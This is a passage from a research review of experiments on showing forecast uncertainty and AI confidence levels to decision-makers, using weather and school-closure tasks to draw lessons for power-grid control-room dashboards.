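When each extra forecast cost 1 cent, people viewed far fewer, and the first one they saw began to affect their decisions. Those who saw the lowest forecast first switched the circuit off less often. The next forecast would have shown them the highest value in the set, but some people in this group rarely or never asked for it. They left the circuit on in 69% of the trials with dangerous winds, compared with 34% for the others in the group, and finished with an average bonus of −15 cents, compared with 81 cents.

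A one-cent cost would probably not deter operators, as Matzen and colleagues acknowledge, but the result is a reason to be careful with dashboards that show one scenario and hide the others in a menu. Of 144 participants who saw a fixed order, only 19 described it correctly.

### Bands, dots and numeracy

Karagappa and colleagues compared five ways of drawing an interval on a time-series chart. They asked 94 people from varied backgrounds to estimate the probability that a future value would fall within a given range, using a slider from 0 to 100. Markers of varying colour strength led to significantly larger errors than the other four designs. A plain band did about as well as overlapping bands, fading colour or circles of varying size, so this experiment gives little reason to replace it with a more elaborate design.

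In a second experiment, 31 people working in health and neuroscience used three of the designs. The circles had the best median result, but their advantage over fading colour was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.058). Neither experiment included a decision task.

In the second experiment, participants with higher numeracy (the ability to work with numbers and probabilities) made smaller and more consistent errors. Those who used line charts more often had slightly higher numeracy, but the correlation was only 0.27, so familiarity with charts is a poor substitute for testing whether someone can read a probability from one.

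Numeracy may also affect how likely people think the different values within a band are. In a 2015 study by Tak and colleagues, which Joslyn and Savelli describe, most participants assumed that values near the centre of an interval were more likely, but those with low numeracy assumed a flatter distribution. Someone who spreads the 90% probability evenly across the power line's six-hour band, and correctly adds the 5% above it, would estimate a 23% chance of exceeding the limit instead of 16%. An operator whose threshold for acting is 20% would then act when it was better to wait.

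Dotplots avoid some of this guesswork because they show which values are more likely. In one experiment, participants combined readings from sensors that disagreed. Those who saw only single values tended to take a simple average, while those who saw the uncertainty gave more weight to the more reliable sensors. Dotplots and curves of the whole distribution led to better weighting than intervals did. The task is closer to control-room work than most in this literature, since operators also have to reconcile conflicting measurements.

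### Adding the forecaster's confidence

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when forecasters add a rating of their own confidence to a dotplot. In each of two experiments, 90 online workers decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night from an imaginary budget, and failing to send them before a freezing night cost $6,000. The cost-loss threshold was therefore one in six, or about 17%.

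In the first experiment, every dotplot had a standard deviation of 2°F. The best policy was to send blankets whenever the average forecast was below 33.94°F, because at that point the chance of freezing is about 17%. The researchers estimated the temperature at which each person switched from sending blankets to withholding them. People took more risk than was optimal without a confidence rating and were too cautious with a low one. With medium and high ratings, their switching temperatures fell in between.

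When forecasts had a low confidence rating instead of no rating, 46 of the 90 participants raised their switching temperature by less than 1°F, 19 by 1–2°F and 17 by more than 2°F. For someone who started at the optimum, a 2°F rise would mean sending blankets at a 2.4% chance of freezing instead of 17%. Whether that is excessive depends on what "low confidence" means. If it means that the true standard deviation is 3°F, the optimal switching temperature rises by only about 1°F.

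Everyone saw the forecasts without ratings first, so practice may explain part of the increase in caution. It might also explain why people were more cautious with even a high rating than with no rating. Participants saw the high, medium and low ratings in random order, so the comparison between those is more dependable.

The second experiment also varied the spread of the dots. People became more cautious as the spread increased, as they should have, and the ratings had a smaller effect than in the first experiment. With a low rating, between 32% and 41% of participants, depending on the spread, took more risk than they did with no rating. Trust was highest for forecasts with a high rating, but the spread had almost no effect on it, even when the standard deviation tripled from 1°F to 3°F.

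In a study published in August 2026, Fygenson and colleagues showed both kinds of uncertainty on a time-series chart. They used the wildfire task and the payoffs from the free version in Matzen and colleagues' experiment, so the threshold was again 35%. In the first of three experiments, 296 members of the public saw a 50% band for wind speed, either with a text rating of low or high confidence or without a rating.

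A low rating did not simply make people more cautious:

| Chance of dangerous winds | Best decision | Effect of a low rating on the odds of switching off, compared with no rating |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Leave on | Increased by about 80% |
| 50% | Switch off | Reduced by about 25% |
| 75% | Switch off | Reduced by about 40% |

These figures are the study's coefficients converted into changes in odds, meaning the chance of switching off divided by the chance of leaving the circuit on. Low confidence made people less willing to follow whichever action the forecast supported. Padilla and colleagues found only a move towards caution in their first experiment, but their statistical model would have missed this pattern because it allowed a rating to change the temperature at which people switched, but not to weaken the effect of the forecast itself.

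If a low rating means that the true spread is twice as wide as the chart shows, and errors are normally distributed, a displayed 25% chance becomes about 37%, which is just enough to justify switching off. The extra caution at 25% could therefore be sensible. A displayed 75% becomes 63% and 50% stays the same, so switching off is still the better choice in both cases, and hesitating would not be sensible. In a control room, that hesitation could delay a necessary remedy just because a forecaster had been honest about the model's limits.

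The other two experiments, with 314 and 312 participants, compared text with colour, blur and transparency. Most versions had effects similar to text. In an exploratory analysis, transparent icons and a dark "fog" around the band had larger effects below the threshold and smaller ones above it. Medium and high ratings did not consistently lead to different decisions, so a three-level scale may add clutter without much information.

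### Better reading and better decisions

People can make good decisions with a chart they misunderstand. In Fygenson and colleagues' task, the 50% band stayed below the limit or just touched it whenever the chance of dangerous winds was 25% or less. Someone who switched off whenever the band crossed the limit would have chosen correctly every time, even if they thought the band showed the lowest and highest gusts of the next hour. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that people understood the band.

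The temperature experiment shows a similar gap. Joslyn and Savelli found that people made better decisions with an interval than with a single temperature. They also found that people decided about equally well with the bracket and the text, even though many misread the bracket. Yet they report that misreading it harmed decisions about heat and freeze warnings. Both findings can be true if many forecasts lead to the same decision under either reading, and misreading only does harm when the forecast is near a threshold.

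A graphic can also change how uncertain a forecast seems without changing people's decisions. In a 2019 study by Mulder and colleagues, participants made shipping decisions based on forecasts of ice thickness, shown as ensemble lines, a fan chart, a box plot or a sentence giving the chance of ice more than one metre thick. The ensemble lines made the forecast seem more uncertain, but decisions did not differ consistently between the formats.

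Other studies suggest that the benefits depend on the level of risk. In two experiments with tornado warnings, maps with colour-coded probabilities led to more protective action than the usual warning area, but mainly where the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%. This is discouraging for operators, who under the cost-loss rule should often act at much lower probabilities, such as the 10% threshold for rerouting power.

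A control group that sees no uncertainty information also matters, because an experiment that compares only uncertainty displays cannot show whether any of them improves on what people would have assumed anyway. Members of the public who see a single temperature already expect some error, and they correctly expect more of it at longer lead times. In Joslyn and Savelli's work, participants without an interval expected a wider range of temperatures than those who had one. The interval helped by showing *how much* uncertainty there was.

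Asking users which display they find clearest is also not enough to establish which one they read most accurately. In a study of climate graphics, people's ratings of how well they understood a figure were largely unrelated to whether they answered questions about it correctly.

### What may carry over to trained operators

Professionals also make the deterministic construal error. Joslyn and Savelli cite a 2019 study in which a third of professional weather forecasters took stronger colour on a map of the probability of rain to mean more rain. In 2020, researchers asked users of a US temperature outlook who worked in emergency management, agriculture, water and energy to explain it. Almost half thought that a grey area meant normal temperatures, when it showed the *probability* of near-normal temperatures. Some emergency managers have also misread the hurricane cone as the extent of the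 storm.

These professionals interpreted particular maps, whereas operators may use the same dashboard on every shift. Training and repeated use could reduce such errors, but a short explanation may not be enough. Zou and colleagues note that in earlier hurricane experiments, people still treated ensemble lines as definite predictions after researchers had taught them to read the display. A control room can check whether misreadings persist by asking operators what a band means before training and again some months later.

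Time pressure might change which format works best. In a 2016 experiment on wildfire evacuation, people made similar decisions with text and maps when they had time to think, but under time pressure they made better decisions with maps that used warmer colours for higher probabilities. So although text may be better at preventing misreadings, a well-understood graphic may be better for an operator with seconds to respond.

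A March 2026 preprint that Fygenson and colleagues cite has the most direct comparison between operators and the public. In a similar wildfire task, different ways of showing uncertainty affected experienced grid operators and members of the public similarly, but the operators tolerated much less risk. This suggests that experiments with the public can help predict which display will make operators more or less cautious, but not the probability at which they will act.

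The payoffs make it hard to judge whether the operators' caution is a mistake. In Fygenson and colleagues' version, participants earned 5 cents for a decision that the outcome proved right, which raises the threshold for switching off from 20% to 35%. A real operator loses money and supply by switching off, and gets no bonus if the wind turns out to be dangerous. Switching off at a 25% chance would lose points in the experiment, but would follow the cost-loss rule if the shutdown and the fire were the only costs.

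## Experiments on trust when forecasts are revised or turn out wrong

Operators see each forecast replaced by a newer one, sometimes within minutes. The newer forecast is usually more accurate because its lead time is shorter, but a source that keeps changing its figure may look unreliable, so forecasters sometimes hold back a revision. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned that destructive winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm was becoming less likely, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

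*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) uses this case to illustrate the dilemma that avoiding inconsistency can cause inaccuracy. **Forecast inconsistency** is disagreement between successive forecasts of the same event, and inaccuracy is disagreement between the latest forecast and the outcome.

### Snow forecasts and school closures

Burgeno and Joslyn measured how much forecast revisions and errors each reduce trust. Psychology students at the University of Washington advised schools whether to close on a Wednesday because of snow. In each of 24 trials, they saw one forecast issued on Monday and another issued on Tuesday, and were instructed to advise closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost 2 points for a closure and 6 for leaving a school open when at least six inches fell, so the cost-loss threshold was one in three. The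 students then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in that week's forecasts from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

The researchers varied inconsistency and inaccuracy separately. In the inaccurate trials they analysed, the snowfall differed from Tuesday's forecast by two inches and was on the other side of the six-inch threshold. They ran the experiment three times and analysed data from 363, 162 and 158 students. The snow figures in the table are examples from the third experiment.

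| Sequence | Monday | Tuesday | Snowfall | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Trust, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and right | 4 in. | 4 in. | 4 in. | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Revised and right | 4 in. | 6 in. | 6 in. | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and wrong | 4 in. | 4 in. | 6 in. | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Revised and wrong | 6 in. | 4 in. | 6 in. | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

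Inaccuracy lowered trust by about 0.4 points in every experiment. Inconsistency lowered it by 0.14 points in the first experiment, 0.20 in the second and 0.35 in the third. The third experiment gives the fairest comparison, because it is the only one in which every revision was as large as the errors and moved the forecast across the threshold.

Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy for consistency. In the comparison closest to that trade-off, students trusted a forecast that was revised and right more than one that was unchanged and wrong. This held in all three experiments, but in the third the difference was only 0.10 points and could be due to chance.

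A forecaster also doesn't know in advance whether a revision will be right. Suppose exactly one of the two forecasts is right, as in the third experiment's revised sequences. Based on that experiment's ratings, revising earns more trust on average than holding back only if the new forecast is right at least 89% of the time. But if upward and downward revisions are equally common, following the new forecast saves points if it is right more than half the time. A forecaster who holds back a revision after being 70% sure of it might therefore protect trust but make the schools' decisions worse.

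The students handled revisions sensibly, relying mostly on the newer forecast. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimate by about 0.8 inches, whereas an extra inch in Monday's raised it by 0.13 inches at most. Few students acted as if a rising forecast would keep rising, although earlier research suggests that people expect this. In the first and third experiments, only 4–12% of their estimates went beyond Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the revision.

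Revisions also affected decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, students advised closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. When it was seven inches, the figures were 91% and 95%. Burgeno and Joslyn describe this as greater caution, since almost all of the difference occurred when the forecast was below the threshold.

The design limits what these decisions can show. In the trials the researchers analysed, six inches or more fell half the time, whatever the forecast. This kept accuracy and consistency independent of each other, but it made the forecasts useless for the decision. Closing was always the better choice, because a 50% chance is above the one-in-three threshold. The design may also help explain why even unchanged, correct forecasts scored less than 4 out of 6 for trust.

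### Adding the probability of six inches

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) followed up with more realistic forecasts in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, using records from a snowstorm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. They analysed data from 398 students, who each made 130 closure decisions with the same costs as before. All saw the expected snowfall, and half also saw the chance of six inches or more, as in "4 inches of snow, however, there's a 30% chance of 6 or more inches". The researchers adjusted some of Tuesday's probabilities to roughly match how often such snowfalls occurred.

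| Measure | Snowfall only | Snowfall and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust after the outcome, from 1 to 6 | 3.82 | 3.99 |
| Change in the odds of a lower trust rating for each inch of error | 17% higher | 13% higher |
| Change in the odds of a lower trust rating for each inch of revision | 4% lower | 10% lower |
| Odds of closing when that was the best choice, relative to when it was not | 23 times | 44 times |

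Showing the probability reduced the damage that errors did to trust but did not eliminate it. The figures in the table imply that, for a five-inch error, the odds of a lower rating rose about 2.2-fold without the probability and 1.8-fold with it. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that an error seems less wrong when the forecast showed that it might happen.

Students who saw the probability were also much better at telling which days called for closure, but the financial gain was small. The researchers estimated that the probability reduced the expected cost of poor choices by about 0.06 points per decision, or about 8 points over 130 decisions, worth 24 cents at the experiment's pay rate. The benefit was smaller when the forecast had changed a lot, because students already decided better in those cases without it.

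Larger revisions *increased* trust in this experiment, the opposite of the earlier result. This may be specific to the storm. Most revisions were upward, and in 72% of those cases more snow fell than even the newer forecast predicted, so students who expected the rise to continue were usually right. Only 31% of the revisions crossed the six-inch threshold, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments. Burgeno and Joslyn also propose a more general explanation, that a revision alerts people to uncertainty and so makes a later error less surprising, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

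The same problem affects the decisions. Each inch of revision raised the odds of closing by 44%, but larger revisions also tended to come with a higher chance of heavy snow. An operator who learned from this snowstorm to expect a rising forecast to keep rising would overreact to a model like the one for the power line, whose past revisions do not predict the next one.

### When two sources disagree

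Operators may also have two current forecasts of the same event, for example one from a supplier's AI model and one from the control room's own simulation. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (2021), Su, Burgeno and Joslyn gave 349 students the snow task with two forecasts from different providers side by side. When the forecasts disagreed, they differed by two inches, and in the trials analysed there was one on each side of the six-inch threshold.

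Before students knew the outcome, disagreement between the two providers lowered their trust in a forecast only slightly, from 3.11 to 2.95 out of 6. It lowered their confidence in their own decisions more, from 3.27 to 2.93. Accuracy had a much larger effect on trust once they learned the outcome, with averages of 3.51 for correct forecasts and 2.40 for wrong ones. A wrong forecast lost slightly less trust if the other provider had disagreed with it, perhaps because students had expected more uncertainty.

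The students roughly averaged the two forecasts, leaning slightly towards the higher one, but those who saw Monday's forecast and then Tuesday's relied mostly on Tuesday's. Averaging is reasonable if neither source has a better record, but if a dashboard shows two models without their records, operators have no basis for favouring the better one.

Disagreement between forecasts made students more uncertain and more willing to advise closing schools. The range of snowfall they would not have found surprising widened from 2.7 to 3.2 inches, and closure recommendations rose from 57% to 63%. Six inches or more fell half the time in the analysed trials, so the extra closures were an improvement. Yet overall the students finished with an average of 72.3 points, barely more than the 72 they would have kept by ignoring the forecasts and advising closure every time.

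### False alarms

In systems that recommend actions, a low threshold for acting prevents more losses but produces more false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, described earlier, shows mathematically that a higher threshold can be worthwhile if false alarms make people ignore warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms have this effect.

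Their participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best threshold was a 20% chance of freezing. A decision aid recommended salting at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of those with the aid also saw the chance of freezing, and a control group saw only the forecast temperature. The analysis covered 354 students. Over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, the results were:

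| Aid's threshold | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

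Participants trusted the aid with the most false alarms the least, and it led to the worst decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate. Participants who had this aid without the probability had an expected cost of $1,084 a night, the same as the control group.

A designer who has already set the best threshold may gain more by showing the probability than by raising the threshold. Raising it from 20% to 30% cut false alarms from 29 to 18. Among students who were not shown the probability, however, compliance with the advice did not improve, and the small improvements in trust and cost could be due to chance. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold saved $59 a night, which closed 45% of the gap between the cost without it and the $920 students would have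 achieved by always following the advice. It also increased compliance, but the increase in trust fell just short of statistical significance.

These results don't show that users tolerate any number of false alarms. Even at the 40% threshold, more than half of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, so the experiment did not test an aid that is usually right. The experiment does show why trust is a poor target for tuning an alarm. Average trust was highest at the 40% threshold, but at that threshold the advice missed 11 of the 18 freezes and students followed it less closely than at 20% or 30%.

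### Early errors and the recovery of trust

Trust may depend on the order of errors as well as their number. In an earlier road-salting experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), students had one period with small forecast errors and another with errors about twice as large. When the large errors came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved. In Lee and See's terms, this trust had poor temporal specificity, because it did not track the change in the forecasts' accuracy.

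The errors affected behaviour too. On nights when salting was the better choice, students who saw only a temperature and those who saw a temperature and a recommendation together salted 63% of the time in the period with small errors and 58% in the one with large errors. Among students who saw a temperature and the chance of freezing, the share rose from 64% to 72%. Part of this rise may be because only these students could see the chance of freezing, which was higher in the second set of nights.

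Revisions did not have a comparable lasting effect in the 2020 snow experiments. Burgeno and Joslyn grouped consistent and inconsistent forecasts under different provider names, expecting trust to rise or fall over six trials. Trust changed steadily in only one of 24 groups of trials, about as many as would be expected by chance. They infer that a revision lowered students' trust in the individual forecast rather than in its provider.

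If operators react to AI forecasts as these students reacted to weather forecasts, errors in a dashboard's first weeks will reduce trust more than the same errors a year later. A control room could reduce this risk by running the model in the background and checking its calibration before operators see its forecasts. This is an inference from short experiments with students, whereas operators use a system for years, and their trust may recover in ways that a single session cannot show. That is one reason to measure trust repeatedly at work, as researchers have done daily with gig drivers.

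### What to do with superseded forecasts

None of these experiments tested operators or control-room dashboards, so the suggestions below are inferences.

A dashboard should show the newest forecast without smoothing it to look steadier. In the earlier example, successive forecasts of the power line's loading at 18:00 were 94%, 97% and 99%, and the chance of an overload at the last update was 41%. If the software averaged the three forecasts, it would show a loading of 96.7% and a 22% chance of an overload. An operator whose threshold for starting a generator is 30% would then wait, even though starting it was the better choice.

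Operators might also do this averaging themselves. In the snow experiments with revisions, Monday's forecast was no longer on screen when students made their final estimate, and they gave it little weight. When two forecasts appeared side by side, students averaged them. Drawing old and new forecasts in the same style on a chart could encourage averaging, even though the newer forecast replaces the older one. A safer design would make the current forecast prominent and show earlier ones faintly or on request, labelled with their time of issue.

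The dashboard could also state whether a revision is unusually large. People in these experiments generally took inconsistent forecasts as a sign of greater uncertainty, but an ordinary revision, such as the power line's rise from 94% to 97%, is no reason for extra doubt. Frequent hourly changes of 8 points would justify more doubt because they would suggest that the model's intervals are too narrow.

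Recommendations may need more stability than forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people may tolerate inconsistent advice less well than inconsistent forecasts, and they cite a study that linked conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina to failure to evacuate among African American residents. An assistant that recommends rerouting when the chance of an overload exceeds 10% would change its advice twice if that chance moved from 9% to 11% and back, although the risk had hardly changed. It could instead show every change in the probability but alter the recommendation only when the probability passes the threshold by a set margin. This adds little expected loss. If an overload causes a loss of 100 units and rerouting a loss of 10, continuing to recommend rerouting at 9% loses only one unit more on average than not rerouting.

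False alarms are harder to recognise in a control room than in the salting task, where students learned the temperature whether or not they had salted. An operator who reroutes power and then sees no overload cannot tell whether rerouting prevented one or was unnecessary. The software could simulate what the loading would have been without the action and record the results. If operators know in advance that most of these simulations should show no overload, they may be less likely to count each such result as a failure of the forecast.

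## Experiments on AI advice shown with a confidence level

The students in the snow and road-salting experiments had little information besides the forecast, whereas an operator often has an opinion before the assistant recommends anything. If the recommendation differs from that opinion, a confidence level such as "80%" could help the operator decide which to follow. Most experiments on this have involved members of the public and AI models that classify things, not operators and forecasts.

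### Decide, see the advice, decide again

In the standard design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. One group also sees how confident the AI is, and the researchers compare that group's final answers with those of a group that doesn't see the AI's confidence.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used two measures of reliance. The switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which the participant adopts the AI's answer. The agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which the participant's final answer matches the AI's. If a participant and an AI initially agree on 70 of 100 cases, and the participant adopts the AI's answer in 15 of the other 30, the switch percentage is 50% and the agreement percentage is 85%. Zhang and colleagues consider the switch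 percentage the stricter measure because the agreement percentage includes cases in which the participant already agreed with the AI.

Neither measure shows whether the participant was right to switch, so researchers also count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define over-trust and under-trust by success rates instead of single outcomes. A user over-trusts an AI by judging it better at the task than themselves when it is worse, and under-trusts it by judging it worse when it is better. Okamura and Yamada infer this judgement from whether the user hands the task to the AI. If the AI succeeds 50% of the time and the user 75%, handing over counts as over-trust even when the AI is right. The drawback is that the researcher has to know both success rates.

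Asking users whether their trust matches an AI system's performance is not a good substitute for measuring the match, because people who trust an AI too much may well believe that their trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relied on users' own judgement of this match and did not measure the system's performance.

### Why confidence levels changed reliance but not accuracy

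Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 cases with help from an AI. Some participants saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and they chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so hard cases were more common than usual.

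Participants who saw the AI's confidence level switched to its answer more often when the level was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The same happened in groups that had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. Seeing confidence levels helped people rely on the AI more selectively, but it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions. Each combination of conditions had only nine participants, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

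Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because people and the AI found the same cases hard. In this invented example, an AI and two operators each judge 200 cases. The AI is right in 75% of them and each operator in 65%, which matches the averages in the experiment.

| Who decides | Right in 100 high-confidence cases | Right in 100 low-confidence cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 | 55 | 150 |
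| Operator A alone | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Operator A, following the AI only when its confidence is high | 95 | 50 | 145 |
| Operator B alone | 55 | 75 | 130 |
| Operator B, following the AI only when its confidence is high | 95 | 75 | 170 |

Operator A uses the confidence level as a designer would hope, yet gets five fewer cases right than by always following the AI. If A is wrong wherever the AI is wrong, both give the same wrong answer in 45 of the low-confidence cases, so A sees no disagreement that would prompt a second look. In the other five cases that A gets wrong, the AI is right. Overruling the AI can therefore never help, and the confidence level has no value for A's decisions. Operator B is no more accurate than A but makes different mistakes, so the same rule works very well for B.

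Zhang and colleagues' participants resembled operator A, because they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. The researchers tried to give half of them an advantage by leaving marital status out of the model and telling them so. But leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so the extra information gave participants little to add. An operator might have a larger advantage, such as knowing about maintenance work that isn't in the model's data. A confidence level would help most if it were low when the operator has such knowledge.

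In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy, but only to 50%, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, but the result suggests that users weigh an AI's confidence against their own, which may be too high.

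### Calibrated probabilities and the prospect-theory adjustment

Few researchers have tested whether calibrating a model changes what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* with 150 online workers who saw rain forecasts and 175 who saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan. In the rain task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they rated how likely they would be to approve the loan, then saw the prediction and could revise their rating. After each case, they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

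The researchers also tested an adjustment based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make choices under risk. According to this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the probability that a person perceives is

*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ / (*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)¹ᐟᵞ

where *p* is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the value that Nizri and colleagues used, 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 16% feels like 22%. Their adjustment runs the formula backwards. To make a user perceive a 16% chance of overload, the display would show about 9%.

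Calibration alone made little difference to how closely participants' ratings followed the model's probabilities, even though it reduced the average calibration error from 9 percentage points to less than 1 in the rain task, and from 6 to less than 1 in the loan task. The original models were not badly miscalibrated, so a worse model might have given a clearer result.

When the researchers applied the prospect-theory adjustment to the calibrated probabilities, the correlation between predictions and ratings was significantly higher than with calibration alone. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between these versions, and only a version with random outcomes received less trust. Measuring trust alone would therefore have missed the adjustment's effect.

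A higher correlation means only that people's ratings rose and fell more consistently with the predictions. Their decisions may not have been better, and Nizri and colleagues do not compare how often each group approved the right loans. The rain task had no right decision, because participants weren't told how bad it would be to cancel or get wet. The value of γ came from a general survey, so it may not suit trained operators, who see the same kind of probability every day.

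### Showing more or less confidence than the model has

The prospect-theory adjustment is one of several ways to display a number that differs from the model's best estimate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, proposed exaggerating confidence to help people make better use of advice. Their participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, detected sarcasm, or estimated a person's income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

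In a first round, people left their answers unchanged about half the time after seeing the advice, although it was more accurate than they were on all four tasks. The researchers used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve final answers. The software converts the confidence to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong), multiplies this by one constant, adds another and converts the result back. If both constants were 1, for example, a confidence of 60% would become 80%.

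The researchers then showed new participants either the original confidence or the exaggerated one. In a British sample, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings but only 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the American and British data combined. It tended to be larger where the advice was more accurate, as one would expect if exaggeration worked mainly by making people follow advice more often. Exaggeration would do harm where people already relied on the advice too much. Vodrahalli and colleagues' model of behaviour predicted that people were most likely to change their answers when the advice was confident and wrong.

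*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint dated November 2026, found a benefit from showing less confidence than the model's record justified. It also had a different aim, which was to improve people's judgement after the AI was gone. The researchers asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. Participants first judged 100 images and learned the right answer each time. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgement, and finally took a test without the AI.

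All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four in five images. A third group saw only the predicted cell type.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Judging by the preprint's fitted curves, and leaving out a small overall bias, a typical participant in this group who stated a probability of 95% was right about 70% of the time before seeing the AI and about 83% afterwards. But these participants did not become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. They had learned to be less certain in general without learning which images deserved less certainty. The final test took place in the same session, so the improvement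 may not last.

These two findings are compatible because the best way to distort the displayed confidence depends on the user's error and the purpose of the display. Exaggerating it helped people who ignored good advice, and showing it cautiously helped people who were too sure of themselves. A control room has both kinds of operator, and the same operator may need one correction in a simulator and the other during a busy shift.

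The main objection is that an altered number misleads anyone who takes it literally. In the power line example, a 16% chance of overload at six hours means 84% confidence that no overload will occur. With both constants set to 1, the exaggeration formula would raise this confidence to 93%, so the displayed chance of overload would be about 7%. With the prospect-theory adjustment, it would be about 9%. An operator whose threshold for rerouting is 10% would wait in both cases, at an average cost of 15.9 units instead of the 10 units for rerouting.

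An operator whose perception follows the prospect-theory formula exactly would see 9%, perceive it as 16% and act correctly. But control rooms often set thresholds in advance, and software may multiply the probability by a cost before any person sees it. Applying a threshold or multiplying by a cost involves no human perception, so there is no distortion to correct. The exaggeration formula would also never show a confidence between 50% and 73%, so it would hide that some recommendations are little better than a coin toss.

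Users may also adapt to the display over time. If advice marked 95% is right only 80% of the time, an operator who sees the outcomes will eventually discount the 95%, and may then discount accurate confidence levels from the same system. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study changes over time. They acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say the method is not ready for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends that designers keep the model's calibrated probability available and disclose any altered version. This rule is safer for a live dashboard, where both operators and software may use the number. A deliberately cautious display is easier to justify in training than in live use.

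### Uncertainty within a written answer

Assistants based on language models can give advice in several sentences, some more reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how finely to show this. Each of 192 participants used prepared answers from a language model to judge eight difficult medical questions, with web links and a search tool for checking. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

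- a bar with a single score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link to check | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
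| Each argument | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and since half of its answers were wrong, this did not improve accuracy. The diagram made people check less, perhaps because it seemed to offer enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. It also made them less confident in their own answers. An operator who sees a similar breakdown of a recommendation might feel less sure but still check less.

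The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because each display also used a different graphic and a different way of estimating uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that these combinations reflect how such systems work in practice. They suggest that the scores did not improve accuracy partly because language models are often overconfident.

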